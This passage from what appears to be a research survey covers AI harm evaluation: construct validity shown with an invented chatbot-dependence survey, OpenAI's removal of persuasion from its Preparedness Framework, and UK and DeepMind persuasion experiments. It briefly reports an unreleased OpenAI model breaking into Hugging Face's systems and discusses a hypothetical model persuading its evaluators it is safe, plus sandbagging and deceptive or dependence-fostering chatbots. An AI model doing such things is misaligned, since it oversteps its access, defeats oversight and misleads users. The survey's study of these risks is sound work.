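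The company's survey has four statements, which users rate from 0 (never true) to 4 (almost always true). Two belong to the distress definition: "I get upset when I can't use the chatbot" and "I have tried to use it less and failed." The other two belong to the displacement definition: "When something goes wrong, I tell the chatbot before I tell any person" and "I see or call people less than I did before I started using it." For each definition, the company adds the two ratings and flags anyone who scores at least 5 out of 8.

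The table shows the measurements for four users. All the names and scores are invented.

| User (invented) | Upset without it | Failed to cut down | Distress total | Tells it first | Less contact with people | Displacement total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 4 | 3 | 7 (flagged) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Omar | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 7 (flagged) |
| Ines | 3 | 3 | 6 (flagged) | 3 | 4 | 7 (flagged) |
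| Paul | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each definition flags two of the four users, so the company would report that half of them are dependent either way. But only Ines meets both definitions. Ruth has a full social life but cannot stop using the chatbot, while Omar has drifted away from his friends and feels fine about it. A reminder to call somebody might help Omar but would be useless to Ruth. Omar's distress score may also be low only because the service has never gone down when he needed it.

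The company could keep the same definitions but use a different instrument. Annotators could read conversations and label each one in which a user says he cannot cope without the chatbot or has told nobody else about a problem. This does not rely on users' memory, but users who have lost touch with their friends may never mention it.

Annotators could also label the chatbot's behavior. ImpactBench, for example, includes tests of whether a model encourages healthy human relationships and avoids encouraging excessive engagement. These labels describe a possible cause of dependence rather than dependence itself, since Omar might still talk only to the chatbot even if it told him to call his friends every evening.

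### Checking what the scores mean

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept in its name. Wallach and colleagues describe seven ways to check it. The quickest is face validity, which means asking whether the definition and the instrument look reasonable. A colleague might notice that neither of the company's definitions covers the grief users might feel when the company retires a familiar version of the chatbot.

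Judging content validity takes more knowledge, because the definition must cover the important parts of the concept and nothing else. In the paper's main example, a test for text that demeans social groups, an evaluator might look for slurs and comparisons to animals. Disabled people could point out that calling them "inspirational" belongs on the list too. To check its definition of dependence, the company might ask clinicians and people who have struggled to give up a chatbot. They might also object to adding the two scores together, since a user who is extremely upset without the chatbot but has never tried to cut down gets the same total as one with a moderate score on both.

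Other checks compare the scores with different measurements. Convergent validity requires the scores to resemble the results of a trusted measure of the same or a similar concept, such as an interview with a clinician. Discriminant validity requires them to differ from measures of other things, most obviously heavy use, since a programmer may have a chatbot open all day and feel nothing when it goes down. If the dependence score simply rises with hours of use, the company learns nothing from the survey that it couldn't have learned from those hours alone.

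Predictive validity means that the scores also predict events outside the survey. If the distress score is valid, high scorers should have a harder time during the next outage. Hypothesis validity is similar, but means that the scores confirm something researchers already know about the concept. This check can be too easy to pass. If researchers knew that isolated people are more often dependent, the displacement score would confirm it almost automatically, because it counts lost contact as a sign of dependence.

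The last check, consequential validity, is about what happens when someone uses the measurement. If the company locked out everyone with a distress score of 5 or more, the lockout might hurt Ruth, and other users would learn to answer differently. If the company offered help only to people with those scores, Omar would get none.

Few AI benchmarks have gone through much of this. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite a review of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16.0 percent had undergone any statistical test of their own properties, and in 21.7 percent the developers did not define what they were measuring.

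Wallach and colleagues answer several objections, including that current tests more or less work and that evaluating AI is not social science. They reply to the second that AI systems do human tasks among people, so measuring their effects is a new kind of social science. This argument is convincing for dependence or demeaning text, but less so for tasks with a checkable answer, such as whether a program runs, where little is lost by skipping a long debate about definitions.

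### What the frameworks add to a search for hazards

The three layers can serve as a checklist. An engineer who lists "false statements" as a hazard then has to ask how they affect readers and public debate, and may come across something like the implied truth effect. According to the summary of *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of AI systems*, an ICML talk on the framework, evaluators may miss relevant hazards if they ignore who uses a system and for what.

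But the checklist needs a set of known harms to start from. Weidinger and colleagues took theirs from earlier taxonomies, and their paper assumes that others have already identified the risks. They recommend open-ended probing, but admit that testers are limited by their own imagination and knowledge, and that new failures are typically discovered after a public release.

Reuel and colleagues rejected the DeepMind taxonomy for their survey because they considered it too narrowly focused on model behavior. That criticism seems inconsistent with the taxonomy, which includes environmental damage, inequality and exploitative data work. A stronger criticism is that a list drawn from existing literature omits whatever earlier researchers overlooked.

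The measurement framework contributes at a different point, after somebody has thought of a concept to measure. In the invented example, the company began with one hazard and ended with two, distress at losing the chatbot and loss of human contact, which have different victims and remedies. Writing the definition down separately also lets people who could not follow a benchmark's code join the argument. The framework would not have helped a company that had never thought of dependence.

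### Who does the work, and who decides

Weidinger and Isaac assign each layer mainly to whoever is best placed to examine it. Model developers are mainly responsible for capability, application makers for human interaction, and governments and other outsiders for systemic impact. A company that sells a chatbot built on its own model is therefore mainly responsible for the first two layers.

The outsiders responsible for the third layer have the least influence over a model's release, and they may lack data. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that some computing providers will not even reveal their data center's zip code, which makes it hard to estimate a model's environmental impact.

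Developers may also lack the right staff. Weidinger and colleagues write that experiments on people require skills in experimental design and ethical review, some of which may be rare in organizations that build AI. Rauh and colleagues suggest that large companies hire across disciplines.

Wallach and colleagues are less strict, telling evaluators that they "don't have to talk to social scientists" to use the framework. They add that doing so is probably a good idea when the stakes are high, and that it helps most while evaluators are defining the concept and checking the scores. By this advice, a company that brings in a psychologist only to run a finished survey misses the stages where the psychologist would help most.

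Weidinger and colleagues say that behavioral experiments are expensive and slow, and describe a trade-off between realistic but slow studies and automated tests that developers can run often. Wallach and colleagues concede that getting the field to adopt their framework would take a lot of work, but neither paper contains a budget.

There are some signs of adoption. Google DeepMind's 2026 experiments on harmful manipulation used human participants, as evaluation at the interaction layer requires. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) cites the DeepMind framework in arguing that evaluators should test finished products, since features such as web search change a model's output. It warns that draft US government guidelines for benchmarks could miss such differences if they rely on direct access to the model and on accuracy alone. A footnote in the 2025 paper on the measurement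 framework says one of the paper's examples comes from real evaluation work in industry. None of this shows that either framework led a company to change a release.

The hardest question the frameworks leave open is what to do when results from different layers conflict. A chatbot might pass every conversation test because it keeps telling users to see their friends, while a survey finds that lonely users see their friends less. Weidinger and colleagues say that evaluators should combine results from all three layers but give no rule for doing so. They want the threshold for "safe enough" to come from a legitimate source, such as an expert group, a democratic institution or a deliberation that includes the people affected.

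Timing makes the disagreement harder to settle fairly. Later evidence is more accurate than early tests, but it arrives when the product is difficult to change. A capability score is usually available before launch, but a two-month study of dependence may not be. Weidinger and colleagues want companies to be able to delay a release or suspend a released product, but they do not say whether a bad result at one layer should be enough to require either step.

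## OpenAI's persuasion category, created in 2023 and dropped in 2025

OpenAI included persuasion in its first safety framework in December 2023, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons, and removed it in April 2025. During that time, a high score for persuasion could in principle have stopped the company from releasing a model. Both versions of the framework are public, so outsiders can check what changed and assess the reasons.

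### The 2023 version

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covers catastrophic risks, meaning hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severe harm to many people. Its four tracked categories are cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which includes a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research. OpenAI planned to rate every model from low to critical in each category and to release only those rated medium or lower in all four once safeguards were in place.

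OpenAI defined persuasion as convincing people to change their beliefs, or to act on them. Strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human work, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, and OpenAI's main worry was that a model could supply it at almost no cost.

| Level | What the model can match or do | OpenAI's concern |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Little, since such articles are common and have little effect |
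| Medium | An op-ed in a reputable outlet, or a talk with a typical person | Cheap labor for scams, biased journalism and political campaigns |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Control of nation-states, theft of secrets |

The gap between medium and high was so wide that a model could become far more persuasive and keep its medium rating. Good salespeople, cult leaders and most politicians fall between a typical person and someone who can change a whole country. OpenAI admitted that its levels were speculative. The levels also measured only whether a model could persuade people, so they did not distinguish honest arguments from manipulative ones.

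OpenAI wrote that its four categories were "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep looking for "unknown unknowns", catastrophic risks that nobody had listed yet. Its Preparedness team was to look for them by following new research and watching for misuse of OpenAI's products, and to argue for new categories in a monthly report to the company's leaders, its board and an internal Safety Advisory Group.

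This was a standing process for identifying hazards, which many safety frameworks lack. But watching for misuse is a poor way to find a hazard like emotional dependence, because a lonely person who talks to a chatbot every night is not misusing it. OpenAI wanted the advisory group to have diverse perspectives and technical expertise but did not name any disciplines. The group could only advise, and the company's leaders could decide without it.

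### How OpenAI tested persuasion

OpenAI published its ratings in system cards, the testing reports it releases with its models. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists six releases with such results, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5.

In experiments described in the GPT-4o system card (2024), participants read AI-written articles or talked with a chatbot about political topics, and OpenAI compared the change in their opinions with the effect of articles by professional writers. The AI was no more persuasive than the writers' articles overall but did better in three of twelve comparisons, which put GPT-4o's text just inside the medium risk level. In a separate study of the model's voice, its audio clips were 78 percent as effective as human recordings, and its conversations were 65 percent as effective as human ones. Little of either effect remained a week later. OpenAI rated the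 voice as low risk.

For o1, a model released in December 2024, OpenAI used tests that were easier to repeat. One was based on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The model wrote replies to existing posts, and human raters judged how persuasive they were compared with forum members' replies. The score was the probability that a random reply from the model would beat a random human one. o1 scored between 80 and 90 percent, below OpenAI's 95 percent threshold for clearly superhuman performance, and received a medium rating for persuasion.

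Two further tests had no human participants. In MakeMePay, the model played a con artist and tried to talk another model into handing over money. In MakeMeSay, it tried to get another model to say a secret codeword without noticing. OpenAI counted how often the first model succeeded.

The ChangeMyView test has weak construct validity because a rater can find an argument persuasive without changing her own mind, particularly if she never held the opinion it challenges. The con artist test is even less valid because its target is software, which may be easier or harder to fool than a person. The GPT-4o experiments were better because they measured people's opinions before and after, but the contact was brief and the topics were political, so they could not show how months of personal conversation would affect someone.

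No test came close to measuring whether a model could be a country-wide change agent. A model's effect on a country would depend on who sees the messages, what the other side is saying and whether a changed opinion leads to a changed vote, all standard questions in political science. OpenAI never explained what score on a Reddit test would count as high. The UK AI Security Institute has since run much larger experiments on changes of belief, but these still don't measure effects on a national election.

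### The 2025 version

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI said that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not say which criteria they fail.

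To count as **plausible**, a risk must have an identifiable causal pathway from the AI to severe harm. OpenAI had already sketched some pathways for persuasion in 2023, including election manipulation and the extraction of secrets. They involve more steps than a bioweapon attack, because a manipulated election would cause deaths only through the winner's later actions. But the steps can be described, so persuasion meets this criterion.

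The risk must be **measurable**, meaning that evaluators can test for capabilities that "closely track" the potential for the harm. Persuasion only partly meets this requirement. Experimenters can measure whether people's opinions change after a conversation, but nobody has shown that such changes predict harm to a country. Emotional dependence fits even less well, because it may not require any new capability. A model could become more habit-forming just by becoming more agreeable, and a test of its maximum capabilities would miss the change.

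OpenAI counts a harm as **severe** if it involves the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A stolen election would not qualify unless it led to harm on that scale. But the 2023 threshold was similar, and OpenAI tracked persuasion then, so severity alone cannot explain the removal. Slow harm could also qualify, because the definition does not require all the injuries to come from a single event. If a chatbot with 500 million users contributed to grave injury in one user out of 100,000, that would be 5,000 people.

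To count as **net new**, an outcome must have been impossible with the tools of 2021 at the same scale, at the same cost and for the same kind of attacker. An influence campaign by a large state probably fails this test, because governments had propaganda long before 2021. A small group that could hold a tailored conversation with every voter in a country, which OpenAI worried about in 2023, would probably pass because it could not have afforded the staff in 2021.

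The harm must be **instantaneous or irremediable**, meaning that people feel it at once or there is no feasible way to remedy it. Persuasion fits this criterion less well than the others. It usually works gradually, a company can change its model, and opinions can change back, as most did within a week in the GPT-4o voice study. An election is a harder case because a country may be unable to undo the result even if voters later change their minds.

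Emotional dependence also seems to fail this criterion, because a user can recover and a developer can fix the product before many more people get hurt. This assumes that someone notices the harm, but without a tracked category, the framework assigns no one to measure it. A death linked to a chatbot cannot be undone, although the company could still act before there were thousands of deaths.

These criteria suit a catastrophe that a company must prevent because it would have no chance to respond afterward. With slow social harm, the company has time to respond but may see no clear sign that it should. OpenAI took the five criteria partly from Meta's framework, published shortly before.

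OpenAI was also more flexible with other risks than with persuasion. It tracks AI self-improvement, which does not itself injure anyone, because faster AI research could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". One could argue much the same about a model that can talk almost anyone, including the people who supervise it, into anything.

Nuclear and radiological risks also failed the criteria, but OpenAI made them a research category, a new class for risks it considers worth studying but not yet ready for tracking. Persuasion did not become a research category, and the others cover only parts of it. Long-range autonomy covers a model that tricks people while carrying out an attack, and another category covers deception aimed at a model's safeguards.

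### Where persuasion went

OpenAI's second reason was that many persuasion risks need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It mentioned its work on technical standards and state laws for labeling AI-generated content. Within the company, OpenAI relied on three other measures to address persuasion. The Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, bans using the company's products to manipulate political views. Usage rules restrict political campaigning and lobbying. Investigators look for misuse such as influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion.

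OpenAI also said it would keep studying the "persuasive and relational capabilities" of its models, including their effects on emotional well-being. Psychologists or political scientists could still work on the subject there, but their findings would no longer feed into a rating that could hold up a release.

Two of the three measures are aimed mainly at people who use a model against others. They can stop a campaign manager from running ten thousand fake accounts, but they do little for a user whom the chatbot itself is misleading, because that user has broken no rule. The Model Spec could help, since it governs the model's behavior, but testing is needed to show whether the model follows it.

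### The dispute over the removal

Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions the next day for the *Fortune* report *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. The main defender of the change they quoted was an AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke anonymously because his employer had not authorized him to comment. He thought it reasonable to deal with disinformation and other malicious persuasion through the terms of service. He said persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more amorphous than a chemical attack or a cyberattack.

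Persuasion is also less clearly a hazard, since it can do good. Goldman and Kahn mention research at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. A high persuasion score would not distinguish that chatbot from one that spreads the theories.

The difficulty of testing persuasion is a better reason to put little trust in the scores than to stop testing, especially since OpenAI kept other hard-to-measure risks, such as models deliberately underperforming on tests, as research categories.

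Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution and other policy institutes, objected that the decision ignored context. She told *Fortune* that persuasion may be "existentially dangerous" to children, to people who know little about AI or to people in authoritarian states. In effect, she was objecting to the severity criterion. OpenAI adds up deaths and economic damage across a whole society, while Radsch starts with the people most likely to be hurt, as a sociologist might, and so can count a hazard as grave even if it never kills thousands.

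Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI who founded a group that fights AI-manipulated content, called the downgrade a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. He wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might give a risk lower priority just as their models approach it.

The timing makes that worry understandable. OpenAI released o3, a stronger model than o1, a day after the new framework, so it never had to publish a persuasion rating for o3. But no model it had rated by then scored above medium, and there is no public evidence that o3 would have scored high.

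In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz challenged the fifth criterion. He accepted that ordinary persuasion risks belong elsewhere and that society has to deal with many of them. His concern was the old critical level, at which a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. People under its influence might not want to undo the harm, and the model could convince its evaluators that it was not dangerous. Persuasion would then be irremediable. This is a good argument about a model far beyond any that OpenAI had tested, and a preparedness framework is supposed to cover such models.

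*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post that criticizes much of the new version, supports removing the persuasion category. Its author was somewhat worried about models that manipulate or deceive, but less about the changes in people's opinions that OpenAI had focused on. This suggests a narrower category than the one OpenAI dropped.

They also disagreed about the search for unknown unknowns, which the 2025 version no longer mentions. Mowshowitz considered the omission a real loss, because OpenAI would now revise its list only after a new risk became known. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the omission, on the grounds that the search had never made sense and OpenAI had ignored it. If OpenAI did ignore it, the company lost little in practice. The new version does describe a "holistic risk assessment" that can draw on academics and independent experts, but OpenAI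 names no disciplines there either.

The anonymous researcher and Radsch were partly talking about different hazards. Usage rules are a sensible way to deal with a propagandist who uses ChatGPT, and the case for removing that hazard from a list of catastrophes is fairly strong. The case is much weaker for harm that a model does to its own users, because neither usage rules nor the search for misuse was designed to find it.

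### Whether persuasion or mental health came back

OpenAI began to treat mental health more seriously in 2025, but outside its Preparedness Framework. In October it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models, but set no threshold for it in the framework. In December its chief executive, Sam Altman, advertised for a new head of preparedness. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks AI Safety-Focused 'Head of Preparedness'* (2025) quotes him as saying that the company had seen "a preview" that year of how models might affect mental health. The job included responsibility for the framework, but OpenAI did not go on to add a mental health category.

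OpenAI brought manipulation back in May 2026 in a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations under California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice.

The document lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks and gives examples such as election interference and coordinated campaigns to sway public opinion. By then, Google had made the opposite choice from OpenAI and given harmful manipulation a threshold in its main framework.

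The category's return is mostly formal. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but not for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It defines no levels of manipulation and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. Yet it defines three levels for loss of control, even though it describes most of them as exploratory too. The document does not mention mental health, and its examples of severe harm are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, neither of which resembles a harm spread thinly over millions of conversations.

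OpenAI stressed that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The *Financial Times* later reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team behind the framework, which the company denies (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) connects the decision to an unreleased OpenAI model that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to a coming model, Astra, that seemed close to the critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger monitoring, alignment and security, but does not mention persuasion or mental health. When OpenAI explained that month why it had created the framework,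 it named biological, chemical and cyber capabilities and self-improvement, but not persuasion.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company was still applying the existing framework in September, when it gave Astra its first critical rating for cybersecurity. OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten version by early December 2026, so the framework that governs its releases still has no threshold for persuasion or mental health.

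## The UK AI Security Institute's persuasion experiments

When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute was close to finishing the largest persuasion experiments up to then. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports that 76,977 people each discussed politics with one of 19 AI models. OpenAI had tested how persuasive each finished model was. The institute also wanted to know what makes a model persuasive. Knowing this helps in listing hazards because it suggests who could build such a model and what side effects to expect.

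The paper lists the authors' employers, which include the institute, Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT, but not their disciplines. Several are social or behavioral scientists. Helen Margetts is a political scientist and Christopher Summerfield is a cognitive neuroscientist. Gizmodo's *Chatbots show promise in swaying voters, researchers find* describes David Rand as a professor of information science, marketing and psychology. Kobi Hackenburg and Luke Hewitt designed the experiments and also helped train the models, so the team did not divide neatly into persuasion experts and AI experts.

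### How the experiments separated the causes

The participants were UK adults from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. They rated a political position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model that argued for it, and rated it again. The 707 issues were politically balanced and covered subjects such as healthcare and immigration. A control group gave ratings without having a persuasive conversation. A model's effect was the difference between the two groups' final ratings, which averaged 9.4 percentage points.

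The effect of model size is hard to isolate because companies also train their larger models differently. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore took models of many sizes whose weights anyone can download, and trained them all to converse using the same 100,000 example dialogues. Any remaining difference in persuasiveness should come mainly from scale, meaning the amount of computation used in the original training.

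To study training, the researchers kept the model the same and added a reward model, a second AI that had learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies change people's minds. At each turn the first model wrote at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked one. To study prompting, they randomly assigned each conversation one of eight strategies. They tested personalization by giving some models the participant's first rating and the reasons for it, and in some cases details such as age, gender and party.

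| Change | Comparison | Effect on opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation | Open models with identical chat training | +1.8 |
| OpenAI's update of GPT-4o | March 2025 version against August 2024 version | +3.5 |
| Reward model picks the replies | The same open models without it | +2.3 |
| Instruction to argue with facts | Instruction to "be as persuasive as you can" | +2.3 |
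| Personal information | The same kinds of model without it | +0.4 |

### Facts did more than personal data

Personalization never added as much as one point in these experiments, although many people had worried that AI would persuade by tailoring its arguments to each person. The best strategy was to supply a lot of facts and evidence. Most of the candidate strategies came from social science, but two of these did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive: deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views at length, and moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values.

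Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the researchers randomized the instructions, not the number of claims, and an instruction to use facts may change a conversation in other ways.

For all models together, the estimated gain in persuasiveness is about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computation. At that rate, a model with 10,000 times the computation would still be about six points more persuasive, a bigger gain than any of the prompts produced. But Hackenburg and colleagues show that the next tenfold increase, which would be very expensive, would probably add less than OpenAI had just added by updating GPT-4o.

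### The dispute over personalization

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had found more cause for worry. They had ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3 write advertisements and political appeals for particular kinds of people, such as an iPhone ad for extraverts, and tested them on 1,788 participants. Matching the message to the person had a significant effect in 20 of 33 tests. In one, people who saw an ad for a weekend in Rome written for their personality were willing to spend $117 more than people who saw a generic ad. A similar test with sneakers found no significant effect.

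Matz and colleagues mostly asked people how persuasive they found a message, and often compared a message that suited the reader with one written for someone else. Hackenburg and colleagues instead measured changes of opinion and compared personalized conversations with ordinary ones. As in OpenAI's ChangeMyView test, a high rating does not show that anyone changed their mind. The ordinary conversations were also partly tailored, since any chatbot can respond to what a person types, which may have left little for the extra data to add.

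*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found that people rate real political ads as more persuasive when the ads suit their personality. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the institute's much larger experiments, however, conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message.

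Hackenburg and Margetts had earlier found no benefit from tailoring messages to people's demographics. After Teeny and Matz objected, Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that one experiment could not rule out such a benefit. Personalization therefore still belongs on a list of hazards, but the evidence that it has a large effect on political opinions is weak.

### More persuasive, less accurate

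The institute's team used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations, and it rated 81 percent of them accurate. Accuracy was lower where persuasion was strongest. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The same version was more persuasive than its predecessor, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower.

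Hackenburg and colleagues also selected the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive. These moved opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. About 30 percent of the claims in them were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps models make false claims because they run out of good facts when they have to produce 20 in a few minutes. The accuracy scores are fairly reliable, since two professional fact-checkers largely agreed with the AI's ratings. But they checked only 198 messages, all from the older GPT-4o, so they did not confirm the newer models' low scores.

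These results change what belongs on a list of hazards. They suggest that a campaign could spread falsehoods unintentionally, just by choosing the most persuasive chatbot. A list written in 2023 might instead have included a huge model that uses personal data to tailor lies to each voter. The campaign might not need a huge model either. Using the reward model raised the persuasive effect of an open model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the 2024 version of GPT-4o. Rules that apply only to the largest developers would not cover whoever did this.

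Developers also have to consider their own updates, because a company that repeats its persuasion tests only when it trains a larger model would have missed the change in GPT-4o. The experiments do not settle whether giving someone more claims than they have time to check is manipulation or only persuasion.

### Voters, quiz takers and champion debaters

Hause Lin and colleagues, including Rand, tested persuasion about candidates instead of policies in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). About two months before the 2024 US election, 2,306 Americans rated their preference between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of them. In a *Nature* commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), Vargiu and Nai put the average effect at 2 to 3 points out of 100.

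The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her, roughly four times the effect of traditional political ads, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. Chatbots had much larger effects on opposition voters among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections, moving them by about 10 points. The effects also reached double digits in Massachusetts, on a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. The effects in the presidential race were probably smaller because Americans held firmer opinions about Trump than about psychedelics.

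In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts. A developer that looked only at average accuracy would miss this partisan difference, but a political scientist might check for it.

Neither team compared AI with human persuaders. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025, often cited under Philipp Schoenegger's name) did so with a quiz. Its 40 authors come from departments of psychology, economics, communication, sociology and mathematics, among others. Of the 1,242 participants, 888 answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a human who earned money by steering them toward a particular answer,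 which was sometimes wrong.

People chose an answer 67.5 percent of the time when Claude argued for it and 59.9 percent of the time when a human did. These figures overstate the persuasion, because people who took the quiz alone got 70.2 percent right and so often needed no help to choose a correct answer. The wrong answers are a better test. Accuracy fell to 55.1 percent when Claude argued for them and to 62.4 percent when humans did.

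Claude's advantage over the humans shrank by about a point with each question, apparently because people trusted it less after they caught it arguing for a wrong answer. In a follow-up, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 had no significant overall advantage, though it was better than the humans at misleading people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models (2025)* likewise found that how AI persuaders compare with human ones depends heavily on the context.

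The institute then tested models against stronger opponents. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. Newer models still beat the debaters by 4.6 points and beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. This supports the earlier finding about facts, although the restriction also changed the AI's speed and the length of its messages. Participants' sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims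 that were false.

### From a survey answer to a vote

External validity, or whether a result holds outside the experiment, is the main difficulty for persuasion research because experimenters pay people to have a conversation that most voters would never start. Participants in the 2025 experiments could have left after two exchanges without losing their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, so they were not continuing only for the money. However, they had chosen to take a survey, and no rival campaign was countering the arguments they heard.

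If a campaign's chatbot moves people by 10 points, and one voter in 100 talks to it for long enough, average opinion in the electorate moves by a tenth of a point. Even those who talk to it may not change their vote, since someone who moves from 20 to 30 on the scale still opposes the policy. But in the experiments with debaters, 48 percent of those who opposed a policy at the start supported it after talking to the AI.

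Most of the effect also fades. A month after the conversation, about a third of it remained in Lin and colleagues' US experiment, and 36 to 42 percent remained in the institute's 2025 work with GPT-4o. In September 2026 the institute's researchers recontacted participants from the debater and canvasser experiments, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

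The 1.9 points are some evidence that the persuasion was real, because people who had only told the researchers what they wanted to hear would probably not have kept it up for ten months. But a campaign that relied on one conversation would need to hold it shortly before the election. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would maintain or strengthen the effect, which matters for ordinary chatbot users because they may come back every day.

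Opinions may also be the wrong thing to measure. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Arguing with facts about the issue was the best strategy for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting people to sign.

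The researchers compared only 15 versions in the first experiment and eight in the second, so they could have missed a modest link between opinions and actions. Still, the AI won most of its extra signatures from people who already supported the cause. A chatbot could therefore affect an election by getting one side's supporters to vote, and a survey of opinions would show almost no change. But signing a petition a minute after the conversation is much easier than going out to vote three weeks later.

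It is hard to say how many voters such chatbots reach. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to exchange text messages with the public. They note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Those chatbots normally have no instruction to persuade anyone, so the experiments are better evidence of what a campaign or a developer could do on purpose than of what happens in everyday use.

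Voters may also be more suspicious than survey participants. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a chatbot that tried to correct mistaken beliefs about economics changed fewer minds when people thought it was politically biased. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which used 60 of the institute's policy positions, found that a chatbot persuades less if people learn beforehand that it is meant to persuade them. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), Lin and colleagues' participants knew the chatbot was meant to persuade them, so it might have persuaded them more if they hadn't known.

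Telling people that a message comes from an AI seems to do much less. Matz and colleagues found that it made no significant difference, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite another study with the same result. These findings weaken OpenAI's appeal to labeling when it dropped persuasion.

None of the institute's three papers reports that a developer delayed or changed a model because of the findings. The institute itself keeps almost all the transcripts from the debater and canvasser experiments private, partly to protect the participants and partly because a record of which conversations changed people's minds could help someone train a more persuasive model.

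## Google DeepMind's experiments on harmful manipulation

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, designed experiments with human participants to test models against the threshold. It relied on an early version of these experiments when it released Gemini 3 Pro that November. The full set, published in March 2026, involved 10,101 people in three countries.

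### What the threshold covers

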